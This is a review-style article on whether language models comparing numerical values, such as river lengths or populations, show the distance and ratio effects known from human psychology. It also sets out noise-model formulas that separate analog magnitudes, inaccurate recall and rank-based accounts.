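# Distance effects when language models compare numerical values, and whether they show approximate magnitude representations

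## The question and how it is measured in language models

A language model asked whether the Danube or the Nile is longer could reach its answer in two ways. It could recall a specific length for each river, roughly 2,850 km for the Danube and 6,650 km for the Nile, and then test exactly which number is greater, a procedure called recall-then-compare. Or it could form a rough estimate of each river's length and name the river with the larger estimate. Such an estimate is called an analog magnitude representation, an internal quantity that varies continuously with the value but is imprecise, so the representations of close values overlap. Psychologists have been asking since the 1960s which of these methods people use.

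Most of the evidence starts from the distance effect, in which comparisons become less accurate, slower or less consistent as the gap between the two values shrinks. The effect is called "symbolic" when the values are given as words or numerals rather than, say, arrays of dots. People show it reliably, and language models often make more errors on close pairs too. Exact comparison gives no obvious reason for this, since a pocket calculator compares 2,850 with 2,800 as reliably as it compares 2,850 with 6,650. Approximate representations of the two values, however, would overlap more the closer the values are, so the smaller one would sometimes be judged larger. Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models* that psychologists took the human effect as evidence for a "mental number line" on which the mind locates both numbers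 and picks the one further to the right. Shah and colleagues looked for the same line inside language models.

Researchers dispute the inference for both people and models. Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova (2016), in *The Source of the Symbolic Numerical Distance and Size Effects*, proposed that people store number symbols as separate nodes in a network, without an analog scale. A simple formula based on that idea gave nearly the same pattern of difficulty for the digits 1 to 9 as an analog formula did (the correlation was −0.89, negative only because the two scales run in opposite directions). Language models may instead use shortcuts. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models the river question and others like it, and found that an entity's fame and its place in the sentence both affected the answer.

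A model that recalls two values and then compares them can show a distance effect just because the recalled values are inaccurate. Suppose the river lengths it recalls are typically off by 10%. It will put the Danube and the Euphrates, both about 2,800 km long, in the wrong order almost half the time, and the Danube and the Nile practically never, even if it compares the recalled lengths perfectly.

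### Distance, size and ratio

Three effects recur in the literature. The distance effect is that people compare small numbers faster when they are further apart, so they compare 1 with 9 faster than 1 with 2. The size effect is that, when the difference is the same, smaller numbers are easier to compare, so 1 against 2 is easier than 8 against 9. The ratio effect is that difficulty depends on the ratio of the values, not their absolute difference, so 10 against 20 should be as hard as 50 against 100.

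A ratio effect alone would produce both the distance and size effects. The ratio of 9 to 1 is larger than the ratio of 2 to 1, which is larger than the ratio of 9 to 8. The most widely cited model therefore treats the distance and size effects as results of a single ratio effect. *Different sources of the numerical comparison size effect* (Krajcsi and Kojouharova, 2026) contrasts this model with an account in which the two effects are independent and only look like a ratio effect when added together.

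Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, describe a model whose accuracy fell as the ratio of the smaller number to the larger approached 1. They trained a small network on artificial sequences that contained no human language, then tested it on comparisons of three-digit numerals. With 8,192 solved comparisons in its input, the network picked the larger numeral 97% of the time when the smaller was half the larger (400 and 800, for instance), and 68% of the time when the smaller was 14/15 of the larger (700 and 750).

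Weber's law, a nineteenth-century finding about the senses, underlies the ratio effect. Under this law, the smallest change a person can notice is a constant proportion of the starting magnitude: ΔS/S = k, where S is the starting magnitude and ΔS is the just-noticeable change. Someone who can just feel 10 g added to 100 g will need 20 g added to 200 g. The constant k is the Weber fraction, the relative difference needed to tell two magnitudes apart at a stated level of accuracy. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, estimated a Weber fraction of 0.20 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A system with that fraction needs a difference of about 20%, so it tells 100 from 120 as well as it tells 1,000 from 1,200.

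"Gap" can therefore mean at least three things. These meanings differ whenever the values are unevenly spaced, as with the populations of four large countries (rounded, in millions: India 1,450, China 1,420, the United States 345, Indonesia 283).

| Pair | Difference (millions) | Ratio | Log ratio (base 10) | Ranks apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, China | 30 | 1.02 | 0.01 | 1 |
| United States, Indonesia | 62 | 1.22 | 0.09 | 1 |
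| China, United States | 1,075 | 4.12 | 0.61 | 1 |
| India, United States | 1,105 | 4.20 | 0.62 | 2 |

The log ratio is the logarithm of one value divided by the other. It is the natural measure if proportions matter, because pairs with the same ratio get the same value. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) use it for lengths and weights with units in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, they convert both lengths to metres and get log(1.10/1.20), about −0.04. The result is negative because the second length is greater, and it is near zero because the two lengths are close.

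Ranks are the coarsest of the three measures. A count of ranks treats India and China as no closer than China and the United States, and it can change when the experimenter adds a country to the list. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) nonetheless count the gap in ranks in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, because some of their problems give an order but no values. The choice of measure can change a study's conclusion. Cacioli found that the log ratio explained the errors of Llama-3-8B-Instruct better than the absolute difference did, but that the absolute difference better explained the errors of a Mistral model of similar size.

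### What stands in for reaction time

Psychologists usually measure difficulty by timing their participants, but this doesn't work for language models. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge, 2023), a study of GPT-3, explains that the model's response time depends on the length of the prompt (the text it receives), not its content. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Easy and hard questions of the same length take the same amount of computation, so researchers need another measure of difficulty.

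Accuracy is the simplest measure. When a model is asked directly to compare two entities, the one it names is its pairwise answer, and accuracy is the share of pairwise answers that match the facts. If there is a distance effect, accuracy rises from near 50%, the level of guessing, as the gap between the two values widens. Accuracy can't show this effect once a model gets every answer right. When Shaki and colleagues asked GPT-3 which of two numbers was larger, it put so much probability on the correct answer that they could find no effect. They had to make the task less direct by first stating that x is one number and y another, then asking about x and y.

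Answer probabilities show how strongly a model prefers an answer, which accuracy alone does not. Shaki and colleagues divide the probability of the correct answer by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so 0.60 for a correct "yes" and 0.20 for "no" gives a confidence of 0.75. Sasaki and colleagues subtract the log-probability of one answer from that of the other. If a model gives "Nile" 0.6 and "Danube" 0.3, the difference in natural logarithms is about 0.7; if it gives them 0.90 and 0.01, the difference is 4.5. The model prefers the correct answer, "Nile", in both cases, but much more strongly in the second. For answers that take several tokens, such as "110 cm", Sasaki and colleagues average the log-probability over the tokens so that longer answers are not penalized for their length.

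The method can mislead because a model may assign one name a higher probability than another for reasons unrelated to size. Shaki and colleagues worried that common animal names would distort their results, so they chose names of similar frequency. Russin and colleagues had models judge a statement true or false instead of choosing between names.

The order in which the question mentions the two entities can also distort the results, because many models have a position bias, a tendency to choose the first-named or last-named option regardless of what it is. Cacioli's Mistral model scored exactly 50.0% on plain questions such as whether 47 or 83 is larger, which Cacioli attributed entirely to position bias. If the larger number had always been in the same position, the model would have got nearly every question right or nearly every one wrong. To account for this bias, Lehmann and colleagues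 asked about every pair in both orders, with six wordings for each. Their smallest Qwen model was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger entity was in the position the model favoured.

The swap also yields a measure called order-swap inconsistency, the share of pairs for which the model names a different entity when the two are mentioned in the opposite order. Computing it does not require knowing the true values. Inconsistency might be higher for close pairs if a model's preference for the first-named river is the sum of two parts, one that reflects length and a constant bias towards whichever river comes first. Swapping the rivers reverses the length part but leaves the bias unchanged, so the model names a different river only if the bias is stronger than the length part. If the length part shrinks as the gap in length narrows, these cases will be concentrated among close pairs.

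A fourth measure, internal consistency, is the share of pairwise answers that agree with the order implied by the values the model itself recalls. To get these values, Lehmann and colleagues ask for each entity's attribute separately, in three wordings, and keep the number to which the model assigns the highest probability. A model that gives 2,850 km for the Danube and 1,230 km for the Rhine but names the Rhine as longer is inconsistent. If it instead gives 1,000 km for the Danube, naming the Rhine is wrong but consistent. The measure bears directly on recall-then-compare, although the number a model writes when asked for it may not be what it uses when it compares.

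The closest measure to a reaction time is the number of reasoning tokens a model writes for itself before it answers. Russin and colleagues cut this reasoning off at ten lengths between 32 and 1,024 tokens, made the model answer at each point, and recorded the shortest length that gave 90% of its best accuracy. Results with written reasoning may not apply to direct answers, because letting a model reason may change the procedure under study. Lehmann and colleagues found that models of every size relied more on numerical values when they could write out their steps.

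### Looking inside a model

None of these measures directly shows what a model computes, so some researchers examine its internal states. For each token, a model keeps a list of numbers that it updates in a fixed series of stages called layers. An internal state is this list after a given layer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers per token.

The simplest way to use a model's internal states is to measure how similar they are for two numbers. Shah and colleagues assumed that numbers with more similar states would take longer to tell apart, so they used similarity as a substitute for reaction time. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) did the same in *The Representational Geometry of Number*. The link between similarity and reaction time remains an assumption. Shah and colleagues compared the models' internal states but never had the models compare anything.

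A probe is a simple model fitted to internal states to test whether a value can be read from them, for instance whether some weighted sum of a state's 4,096 numbers gives the logarithm of the number in the text. Probes can succeed too easily. Cacioli fitted one with 4,096 weights to only 26 numbers, so it fitted perfectly at every layer, and the quality of the fit could not be used to choose among layers.

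Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the model's internal states. To test whether the model uses it, researchers use activation interventions, in which they change an internal state during processing and see whether the answer changes. Cacioli shifted states along the direction the probe had found and checked that shifts in ten random directions had less effect. Russin and colleagues erased the direction that encoded an item's rank.

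### Written values and remembered values

To answer "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?", a model has to recall the lengths, whereas "Which is larger, 47 or 83?" supplies the values in the prompt. When the values are supplied, exact comparison should succeed however close they are, so a distance effect is stronger evidence against it, though not decisive. Sasaki and colleagues wrote every quantity out in full and found that errors rose for close pairs, but crude cues, such as which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, predicted the models' preferences better than the true gap did. Some written values also need converting before they can be compared, such as 110 cm and 1.2 m, or Cacioli's "three dozen" and "twenty-eight".

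When a model must recall the values it compares, an error can arise in the recall or in the comparison, and accuracy alone cannot separate the two. Recalled values do let researchers check the comparison against the model's own figures, which would be trivial for numbers given in the prompt. But the model may also have seen the answer in its training data. Lehmann and colleagues argue that this matters little because, for most of their pairs, hardly any web page compares the two directly. Their argument is more plausible for two minor stadiums than for India and China.

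The distance effect can reverse when a prompt states an order without giving any values. In an example from Russin and colleagues, Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen, and Owen is taller than Zoe. A reasoner has to link all three statements to place Leo above Zoe, but needs only one to place him above Max. Each extra rank between two people adds a step and another chance of a mistake. Of 18 models compared, 15 became more accurate as distance grew when they compared remembered facts, such as the populations of countries, but less accurate when the order came from statements in the prompt.

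## The distance effect in people and the dispute over its cause

Educated adults almost never misjudge which of two digits is larger. Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, considered three ways they might do it. People might judge numbers the way they judge physical quantities such as length. They might have memorized every pair of numerals with its inequality sign, such as "3 < 9", and look up the answer. Or they might calculate, for example by counting the steps from one number to the other.

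Moyer and Landauer showed people two digits at a time and measured how long they took to pick the larger. People were faster when the digits were far apart, such as 3 and 9, than when they were close, such as 3 and 4. Counting would have produced the opposite result, because there are more steps from 3 to 9. A table of stored pairs gives no reason for one pair to be faster than another, unless people have practised some pairs more. But people do take longer over physical quantities that are close together, and Moyer and Landauer described their digit times with a formula that psychologists also used for such judgements:

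reaction time ∝ log(L / (L − S))

Here L is the larger digit and S the smaller. The natural logarithm is 0.12 for 1 and 9, 0.69 for 1 and 2, and 2.20 for 8 and 9, so the formula produces both a distance effect and a size effect. It depends only on the ratio of the digits, so 4 and 8 give the same value as 1 and 2.

Banks, Fujii and Kayra-Stuart (1976) summarize Moyer and Landauer's model, in which a person first translates each digit into an internal analog magnitude, roughly the logarithm of the digit, and then compares the two magnitudes much as they would compare two sensations. The decision takes longer when the difference between the magnitudes is smaller.

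### Animals compared from memory

Moyer (1973) asked people to compare the sizes of familiar animals, a task closer to the river question than digit comparison is. Paivio (1975) describes the study in *Perceptual comparisons through the mind's eye*. Participants first ranked the animals by size. They then saw two names, such as "frog" and "wolf", and threw a switch under the name of the larger animal. Reaction time fell roughly linearly as the logarithm of the estimated size difference increased. For instance, people were quicker to choose between a horse and a roach than between a horse and a sheep, an example from a 1970s paper by Holyoak.

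People produce a similar curve when they compare visible shapes. Moyer therefore argued that his participants had made an "internal psychophysical judgment", in which they turned each name into an analog representation that preserved the animal's size and then compared the two. Few people know a wolf's size as a number, so recall of exact values is a less natural explanation here than for rivers.

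Paivio considered two ways words alone might explain the result. First, Moyer's participants could have learned during the experiment which names were usually correct. They compared every pair in a set of seven animals, so the largest was always the right answer and the smallest never was. Moyer had checked for this by analysing only each participant's first comparison at each size difference, and he found a similar curve. Second, participants could have relied on word associations from everyday speech, in which people often call elephants big and fleas small. If "big" comes to mind quickly for "bear" but not for "flea", they can answer quickly without representing size at all. Moyer had not ruled this out, and it is also an obvious concern with language models, which learn from text.

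Paivio designed an experiment to weaken both explanations. He had 49 students rate the size of 176 animals and objects on a nine-point scale, and he used the ratings to choose pairs. No participant saw any item twice, so nobody could learn which items were usually the correct answer. Both members of a pair came from the same third of the size range, and items from the middle third appeared equally often with a smaller partner and a larger one. Many pairs also crossed categories, such as a rooster and a table. Reaction times still rose as the difference in rated size shrank.

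In a further experiment, people compared the sizes of things faster from pictures than from printed names. They slowed down when the larger thing was shown in the smaller picture, but printed names in conflicting sizes caused no such delay. Paivio took this as evidence that people consult visual images, a more specific claim than that they have an analog scale. Images can't easily explain how people compare attributes that nobody can picture, such as the populations of countries.

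Holyoak also reports an experiment by Moyer and Bayer (1976) that bears on whether people store sizes or only their order. With artificial materials, decision times depended on the difference between the objects' magnitudes, not simply on how many ranks apart the objects were. People who had stored only a list of names in order of size would not show that result.

### Dehaene's number line

The cognitive scientist Stanislas Dehaene developed the analog interpretation into a compressed number line, on which numbers lie closer together as they get larger. On a natural logarithmic scale, for example, 1 and 2 are 0.69 apart and 8 and 9 are 0.12 apart. If the position of every number is equally noisy, 8 and 9 overlap more than 1 and 2 do, which produces the size effect. The effect can also arise without compression. Verguts, Fias and Stevens (2005), in *A model of exact small-number representation*,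 list rival versions of the line, including one in which the positions of larger numbers are more variable.

If people compare numbers by their positions on a mental number line, the units digit should affect their speed even when the tens digits settle the answer, as they do for 69 and 55. In *The psychophysics of numerical comparison*, Dehaene (1989) showed 20 students a reference number (35, 45, 55, 65 or 75) and then a second number to classify as larger or smaller. Reaction time fell as the logarithm of the distance rose, with a correlation of −0.95. The units digit affected the times even when the tens digits differed, so with a reference of 55, people would tend to be faster for 69 than for 61. Dehaene concluded that people compare whole quantities rather than working through the digits in order.

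A symbolic explanation is still possible if people process the tens and units at the same time and the units interfere with the answer. Dehaene, Dupoux and Mehler (1990) tested this by showing the two digits at different moments. If the units did interfere in this way, showing them first should have changed their influence, but it didn't. However, response times jumped at the edges of the reference number's decade when the reference was 55 or 66, though not when it was 65.

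In the 1989 experiment, response time also depended on whether the answer was "larger" or "smaller". The students took 105 ms longer to classify 65 as smaller than 75 than to classify 75 as larger than 65, but for 35 and 45 the two answers took equally long. The overlap between two positions on a line is the same for either answer, so overlap alone cannot explain the difference. Dehaene's own equation for the results assumes that people compare numbers with reference points at both ends of the range.

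### Links to "small" and "large"

Tom Verguts and Wim Fias attributed the distance effect to the links between numbers and responses rather than to the way numbers are represented. In their neural network model, each number mainly activates its own node, and the number nodes connect to nodes for the possible answers. As the network learns to compare, 9 acquires a strong link to "larger" because it is nearly always the larger number, while 5 acquires a moderate one. The links of 5 and 6 are almost equal, so these numbers are harder to compare than 1 and 9, whose links differ greatly. Krajcsi and colleagues point out that number nodes in this model also activate their neighbours, but that this overlap does not cause the distance effect in comparison. The model has a size effect only if small numbers occur more often than large ones.

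If the effect comes from the responses, it may not match other measures of how much the representations of two numbers overlap, such as priming. In an example from Pollack (2019), *Same-Different Judgments With Alphabetic Characters*, people decide faster that 4 is less than 5 after seeing 3 than after seeing 1. They don't have to compare 3 with 4, so the benefit is more likely to come from something the two numbers share. Van Opstal, Gevers and colleagues (2008) measured both effects with numbers and letters and found that the comparison and priming effects did not always occur together. They concluded that a distance effect in comparison does not imply overlapping representations. Krajcsi and Szűcs (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Symbolic number comparison and number priming do not rely on the same mechanism*.

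The priming effect is evidence that people have overlapping representations of numbers. Van Opstal and colleagues dispute only that the comparison effect measures them.

### Numbers as nodes in a network

Krajcsi and colleagues go further and explain how people compare number symbols without an analog scale. They propose a network of number nodes, which they call a discrete semantic system, where related numbers have stronger connections. Such a network can produce graded effects without a continuous scale. For example, people name a picture more slowly if the previous picture showed something related, and the delay is greater for closer relations, even though the pictured objects do not lie on a common scale. On this account, the distance effect comes from the connections between numbers, or from their links to "small" and "large". The size effect arises separately, because people see small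 numbers more often and so process them faster.

Comparisons of ordinary digits did not show which account was right. When 18 students compared all pairs from 1 to 9, Moyer and Landauer's formula explained 88% of the variation in reaction times and the best network formula explained 89%. The two accounts also fitted the error rates about equally well. But to match the students' average error rate of 2.5%, an analog scale needs a Weber fraction of 0.11. The formula that Krajcsi and colleagues took from Dehaene predicts that a person with that fraction would get 8 against 9 wrong about 22% of the time, whereas adults tell them apart quite reliably.

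One answer from the analog account is that people keep gathering evidence from the noisy magnitudes until they are confident, so close pairs slow them down more than they reduce accuracy. If so, the rate at which people gather evidence should approach zero as the numbers become indistinguishable. Krajcsi and colleagues estimated that rate from the students' times and errors and found that it stayed well above zero for close pairs, though they warn that the estimates may be unreliable.

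To separate the effect of a number's value from that of its frequency, the researchers taught people new symbols for the numbers 1 to 9, borrowed from unfamiliar writing systems. Participants practised matching the symbols to ordinary digits and then compared the new symbols with each other. One group of 14 saw every symbol equally often. Their reaction time fell by about 50 ms for each extra unit of distance, but they showed no detectable size effect. A ratio-based scale should have produced one however often the symbols appeared. Another group of 13 saw the symbols for small numbers more often, roughly as people do in everyday life, and did show a size effect. A third experiment, in which participants chose the smaller number, again found a distance effect and no size effect.

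There is also evidence that the distance and size effects are separate with familiar digits. The Psychonomic Society's *More than a line* describes a study by Krajcsi in which the strength of a person's distance effect did not correlate with that of their size effect. If both came from a single ratio effect, they should correlate.

A supporter of the number line could object that the participants learned the new symbols as an ordered list and never connected them to quantities. The team tested for this by checking whether the new symbols primed ordinary digits. The priming effect was not statistically significant in either group. It was significant in two of the team's three similar unpublished experiments, though in one of these only on the first of five days. It was also significant when the team pooled all five experiments. These additional results weaken the objection.

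### Removing the middle numbers

Frequency explains at most the size effect, so Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2017) designed another test for the distance effect, reported in *Symbolic Numerical Distance Effect Does Not Reflect the Difference between Numbers*. They taught participants symbols for only 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9. Each pair appeared equally often, which fixed how often each number was the correct answer to "which is larger?"

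| Number | Share of its comparisons in which it was the larger |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 7 | 60% |
| 8 | 80% |
| 9 | 100% |

If the numbers' values cause the distance effect, comparing 3 with 7 should be much easier than comparing 2 with 3, because the difference is 4 instead of 1. If the numbers' links to "small" and "large" cause it, the two comparisons should be equally hard, because the shares differ by 20 percentage points in both.

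The links fitted the reaction times of 19 students better than the values did, but neither fitted their error rates better. In a replication with 32 students, the links again fitted average reaction times better, but the values fitted error rates better. Krajcsi and Kojouharova pooled these results with a third data set and found that the links fitted reaction times better for 77% of participants and errors better for 46%, though the second figure is very uncertain (18% to 74%). They give more weight to the reaction times, which carry more information per trial.

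The third data set came from 20 students who did the same task with ordinary digits. The students already knew what the digits meant, so the ordered-list objection is weaker here. Kojouharova and Krajcsi (2018) report in *The Indo-Arabic distance effect originates in the response statistics of the task* that the distance effect again followed the digits' links to "small" and "large". The size effect did not change, perhaps because one session is too short to offset a lifetime's exposure to small numbers.

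The finding is hard to explain with a fixed number line, but links between numbers and responses are not the only alternative. The shares in the table rise in equal steps, as ranks do, so a person who mentally spaced the six numbers evenly would behave the same way.

It also fits poorly with some of the older work. Moyer and Bayer found that magnitude had an effect beyond that of rank. Paivio found a distance effect although no participant saw an item twice, so links formed during the task cannot explain his result. Links formed over years of hearing elephants called big might explain it, although his choice of pairs made that less likely. The two bodies of evidence may also concern different things, since a remembered animal has a visible size and a digit does not. Krajcsi and colleagues themselves accept an analog system for arrays of dots, and for infants and animals, who have no number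 symbols. Dehaene (2007) listed the difference between the coding of symbols and the coding of dots as an important unsolved problem.

### Letters, learned rankings and shared cities

The letters of the alphabet have an order but no magnitudes. Pollack notes from earlier studies that people still show a distance effect when they compare letters by alphabetical order. The effect disappears when people decide only whether two letters are the same.

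Pollack used a same-or-different task to test for magnitude representations. She taught 24 adolescents that Q stood for 1, G for 2, R for 7 and H for 8, and asked whether a letter and a digit stood for the same number. They did worse when the two numbers were different but close, as with Q and 2, than when they were far apart, as with Q and 8. Judgements of sameness may therefore be a better test for magnitude than judgements of order. The evidence is mixed, though, because an earlier study by Pollack and colleagues also gave letters numerical values and found neither a priming effect nor a comparison effect.

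People also show the effect for rankings they have only just learned, but it depends on the kind of relation. *How people mentally represent order and equivalence* (Khemlani, 2023) summarizes experiments in which Ulrich von Hecker and colleagues had participants learn relations between items piece by piece and then questioned them about pairs. When the relation was "older than", participants showed the usual effect, doing better on pairs that were further apart in the order. When it was "is from the same city", the effect reversed in three experiments, and accuracy fell as the distance between the items grew.

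The reversal makes sense if people build a different structure for each relation. "Older than" lets them arrange everyone in a single line, where those far apart are easy to distinguish. "Is from the same city" puts everyone into groups with no internal order. If Ann is from the same city as Ben, and Ben from the same city as Carl, a participant must link two statements to connect Ann with Carl. Longer chains leave more room for mistakes, as they did for most of the models that Russin and colleagues tested alongside people. Performance no longer varied with distance when the experimenters made the groups obvious from the start, which fits this explanation because participants then had less need to build chains.

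Even in people, a distance effect alone does not show that numbers are represented by an analog code. To tell the accounts apart, psychologists had to vary something other than the gap between the numbers, such as how often a symbol appeared, how often it was the right answer, or how far apart the values were for a given difference in rank. In the experiments with the middle numbers removed, the errors were inconclusive, so psychologists also had to rely on reaction times, which are not available for language models.

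## What the competing accounts predict

Without reaction times, researchers have to tell the possible explanations apart by the pattern of a model's answers. There are four main accounts of how a model might compare two remembered values:

- Noisy magnitudes: the model represents each value as an imprecise quantity and names the entity with the larger one.
- Accurate recall: it retrieves the correct number for each entity and compares the numbers exactly.
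- Inaccurate recall: it retrieves a definite number for each entity, often a wrong one, and compares the numbers exactly.
- Ranks: it stores the entities in order of size, with no record of how far apart they are.

Accurate recall is the easiest account to test because it predicts no distance effect. If the model sometimes misreads the question, its accuracy will be lower, but equally so for close and distant pairs. A distance effect therefore counts against accurate recall, unless something else that varies with the gap between the values, such as the entities' fame, is causing the errors. The other three accounts can all explain a distance effect.

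### The noise model

The standard model of noisy magnitudes places each value on a logarithmic scale and adds a random error. The errors for the two values are independent and follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation s. The variances of independent errors add up, so the difference between the two noisy values has a standard deviation of s√2. The answer is wrong only when this combined error reverses the true order, which gives

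P(correct) = Φ( |ln(v₁/v₂)| / (s√2) )

Here v₁ and v₂ are the true values, and Φ is the normal cumulative function, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%.

Suppose s is 0.2, so that a typical error is about 20% of the value. For 100 against 110, the log ratio is 0.095. Dividing it by s√2, which is 0.283, gives 0.34, so the predicted accuracy is Φ(0.34), or about 63%. For 100 against 200, the log ratio is 0.693, the quotient is 2.45, and the predicted accuracy is about 99%. The formula predicts a ratio effect because the two values enter it only through their ratio.

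Psychologists use the same formula for people. *The Approximate Number System Acuity Redefined* applies it to the approximate number system, the proposed analog system for quantities, and calls the standard deviation the Weber fraction, w. *The Mediating Relation between Symbolic and Nonsymbolic Foundations of Math Competence* instead defines the Weber fraction as the ratio a person needs to be right 75% of the time. The two definitions nearly agree, since with a standard deviation of 0.2, the formula reaches 75% when one value is about 21% larger than the other.

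A ratio effect does not show that the scale is logarithmic. On a rival version of the analog account, the scale is linear and the error grows in proportion to the value. *Methodological aspects to be considered when measuring the approximate number system (ANS)*, a research review, gives a formula for that version, which is equivalent to

P(correct) = Φ( |v₁ − v₂| / (w√(v₁² + v₂²)) )

With w at 0.2, this also gives 63% accuracy for 100 against 110 and 99% for 100 against 200. *The Approximate Number System Acuity Redefined* argues for the logarithmic version because the linear one doesn't fit people's accuracy and reaction times simultaneously. That argument can't be applied to language models because it depends on reaction times.

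Either formula has only one adjustable number, so it makes a strict prediction about the shape of the curve. Cacioli's results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct don't fit it well. The model's accuracy rose from 75.2% when one quantity was 1.05 times the other to 89.2% when it was three times the other. With s at 0.2, the value that matches Cacioli's estimate of the Weber fraction, accuracy should have risen from 57% to almost 100%. No single value of s fits both results, since 75.2% requires about 0.05 and 89.2% requires about 0.63. This may be because some of the model's errors had nothing to do with the gap between the quantities, such as failing to work out how many "three dozen" is. If the model had guessed on 22% of the questions, an s of about 0.04 would account for both results. An estimate of the Weber fraction can therefore depend heavily on what the researcher assumes about errors unrelated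 to the gap.

### Why inaccurate recall gives the same curve

As in the example of the Danube and the Euphrates, inaccurate recall can cause a distance effect even if the model compares the recalled values exactly. The resulting curve can be exactly the same as the one that noisy magnitude representations produce.

If the logarithm of each recalled number equals the logarithm of the true value plus an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation s, the probability of a correct answer is again Φ(|ln(v₁/v₂)| / (s√2)). The derivation doesn't depend on whether the error comes from an imprecise representation or a wrong number. With s at 0.2, a model that recalls and compares will also score 63% on 100 against 110 and 99% on 100 against 200. Accuracy alone therefore cannot distinguish inaccurate recall from an analog code, however many pairs a researcher tests.

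Inaccurate recall also predicts how often a model should compare values correctly given the size of its recall errors, which researchers can measure by asking for each value. Lehmann and colleagues measured these errors as the difference between the recalled and true values divided by the average of the two. This is close to the error on a log scale unless the error is large. Errors with an s of 0.2 have an average size of about 0.16, so a model with that average error should get about 63% of comparisons right when the ratio is 1.1.

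This calculation assumes independent errors. A model that underestimates every river by 10% still puts them in the right order. If the errors for two rivers had a correlation of 0.5, accuracy at a ratio of 1.1 would be 68% instead of 63%.

All ten of Lehmann and colleagues' models recalled atomic numbers most accurately and people's social media followings least accurately. If inaccurate recall causes the distance effect, comparison accuracy should rise steeply with the ratio for atomic numbers and slowly for followers. But an analog code could also be more precise for some attributes than for others, so this pattern would not distinguish between the two accounts.

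### What noise means when the answers don't vary

In the psychological model, noise is random, so the same person may compare 8 and 9 correctly on one trial and incorrectly on the next. Researchers usually run language models with greedy decoding, where the model always outputs the most probable token, so repeating a question should produce the same answer. Lehmann and colleagues and Cacioli both tested their models this way.

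A figure of 63% then can't be the chance that the model gets a particular pair right. It is the share of pairs with that ratio that the model gets right, and the noise is a set of fixed errors that differ from one case to another. The errors could be fixed in two ways:

- By entity. The model always treats the Danube as 2,600 km long, whatever the question.
- By prompt. The length it uses for the Danube depends on the wording of the question, the other river or the order of the names.

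Lehmann and colleagues found that models' errors depended on the prompt. They prompted for each value with three wordings and divided the standard deviation of the answers by their mean. A score of 0 means the model gave the same number every time, while answers of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 score about 0.4. Larger models' answers generally varied less than those of smaller models.

If the error in each entity's value is the same in every comparison, noisy magnitudes and inaccurate recall predict the same answers. Under both accounts, the model has one value for each entity, right or wrong, and names the entity with the larger value. No set of pairwise answers could distinguish the accounts. A researcher would need separate evidence about the values, either by asking the model for them or by examining its internal states.

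### Ranks without distances

A model could also show a distance effect without storing any values. Russin and colleagues show this with a model that stores only each item's rank and reads the difference between two ranks with some error. If the items are d ranks apart and the error has a standard deviation of σ, the probability of a correct answer is Φ(d/σ). They set σ to 3 for illustration, which gives 63% for neighbours and 98% for items six ranks apart. Without any error in the ranks, the curve would be flat, as it is for accurate recall. (A model that works out the order step by step from statements in the prompt should show the reverse effect.)

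Ranks and magnitudes make different predictions when the values are unevenly spaced, as the populations of the four large countries are:

| Pair | Ratio | Ranks apart | Accuracy with noisy log values (s = 0.2) | Accuracy with noisy ranks (σ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, China | 1.02 | 1 | 53% | 63% |
| United States, Indonesia | 1.22 | 1 | 76% | 63% |
| China, United States | 4.12 | 1 | almost 100% | 63% |
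| India, United States | 4.20 | 2 | almost 100% | 75% |

If the model compares countries' populations by rank, China against the United States should be as hard as India against China, because both pairs are adjacent in rank. If it uses magnitudes, the first pair should be very easy, and the model should be close to guessing on the second.

This difference can disappear when the values are evenly spaced on a log scale. In a list where each entity is 10% larger than the one below it, the log ratio between two entities is 0.095 times the number of ranks between them. Noisy log values with s at 0.2 then give almost exactly the same accuracy as noisy ranks with σ at 3, at every distance. To separate the two accounts, researchers have to choose entities with uneven gaps on that scale.

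### Swapping the order

The accounts also make predictions about order-swap inconsistency. Suppose the model adds up its evidence for the entity mentioned first:

E = k × ln(v_first / v_second) + b

The number k measures how strongly the gap affects the answer, and b is a constant position bias. The model names the first entity if E is positive and the second if E is negative.

If k = 2 and b = 0.5, a preference for the first-named entity, then the gap between 120 and 100 contributes 2 × ln(1.2), or 0.36. With the larger value first, E is 0.36 + 0.5 = 0.86, so the model names the larger. With the smaller value first, E is −0.36 + 0.5 = 0.14, so the model still names the first entity, now the smaller one. For 150 against 100, the gap contributes 0.81. E is then 1.31 with the larger value first and −0.31 with the smaller first, so the model names the larger value in both orders.

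Here, the gap's contribution, k × ln(ratio), equals b at a ratio of e^(0.5/2), or about 1.28. Answers flip for every pair below that ratio and for none above it.

If the comparison instead passes on only which value is larger, the evidence is a fixed amount, +c or −c, plus the bias. The model never flips if c is greater than the bias, and always flips if c is smaller. If the bias varies from prompt to prompt, some pairs will flip and others won't, but close pairs will flip no more often than distant ones. A model that recalls values and applies a strict greater-than test should therefore be equally inconsistent at every gap, even if the values are wrong, as long as they stay the same when the order changes.

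That last condition is the weakest part of the argument, because if the recalled values do change with the order, close pairs will flip more often under a strict greater-than test too. If a model is right with probability p in each order, and the two answers are independent, it flips with probability 2p(1 − p). With s at 0.2, that is about 47% at a ratio of 1.1 and 1% at a ratio of 2.

The direction of the flips can help distinguish a constant bias, which pushes them all towards the same position, from independent recall errors, which should favour each position about equally.

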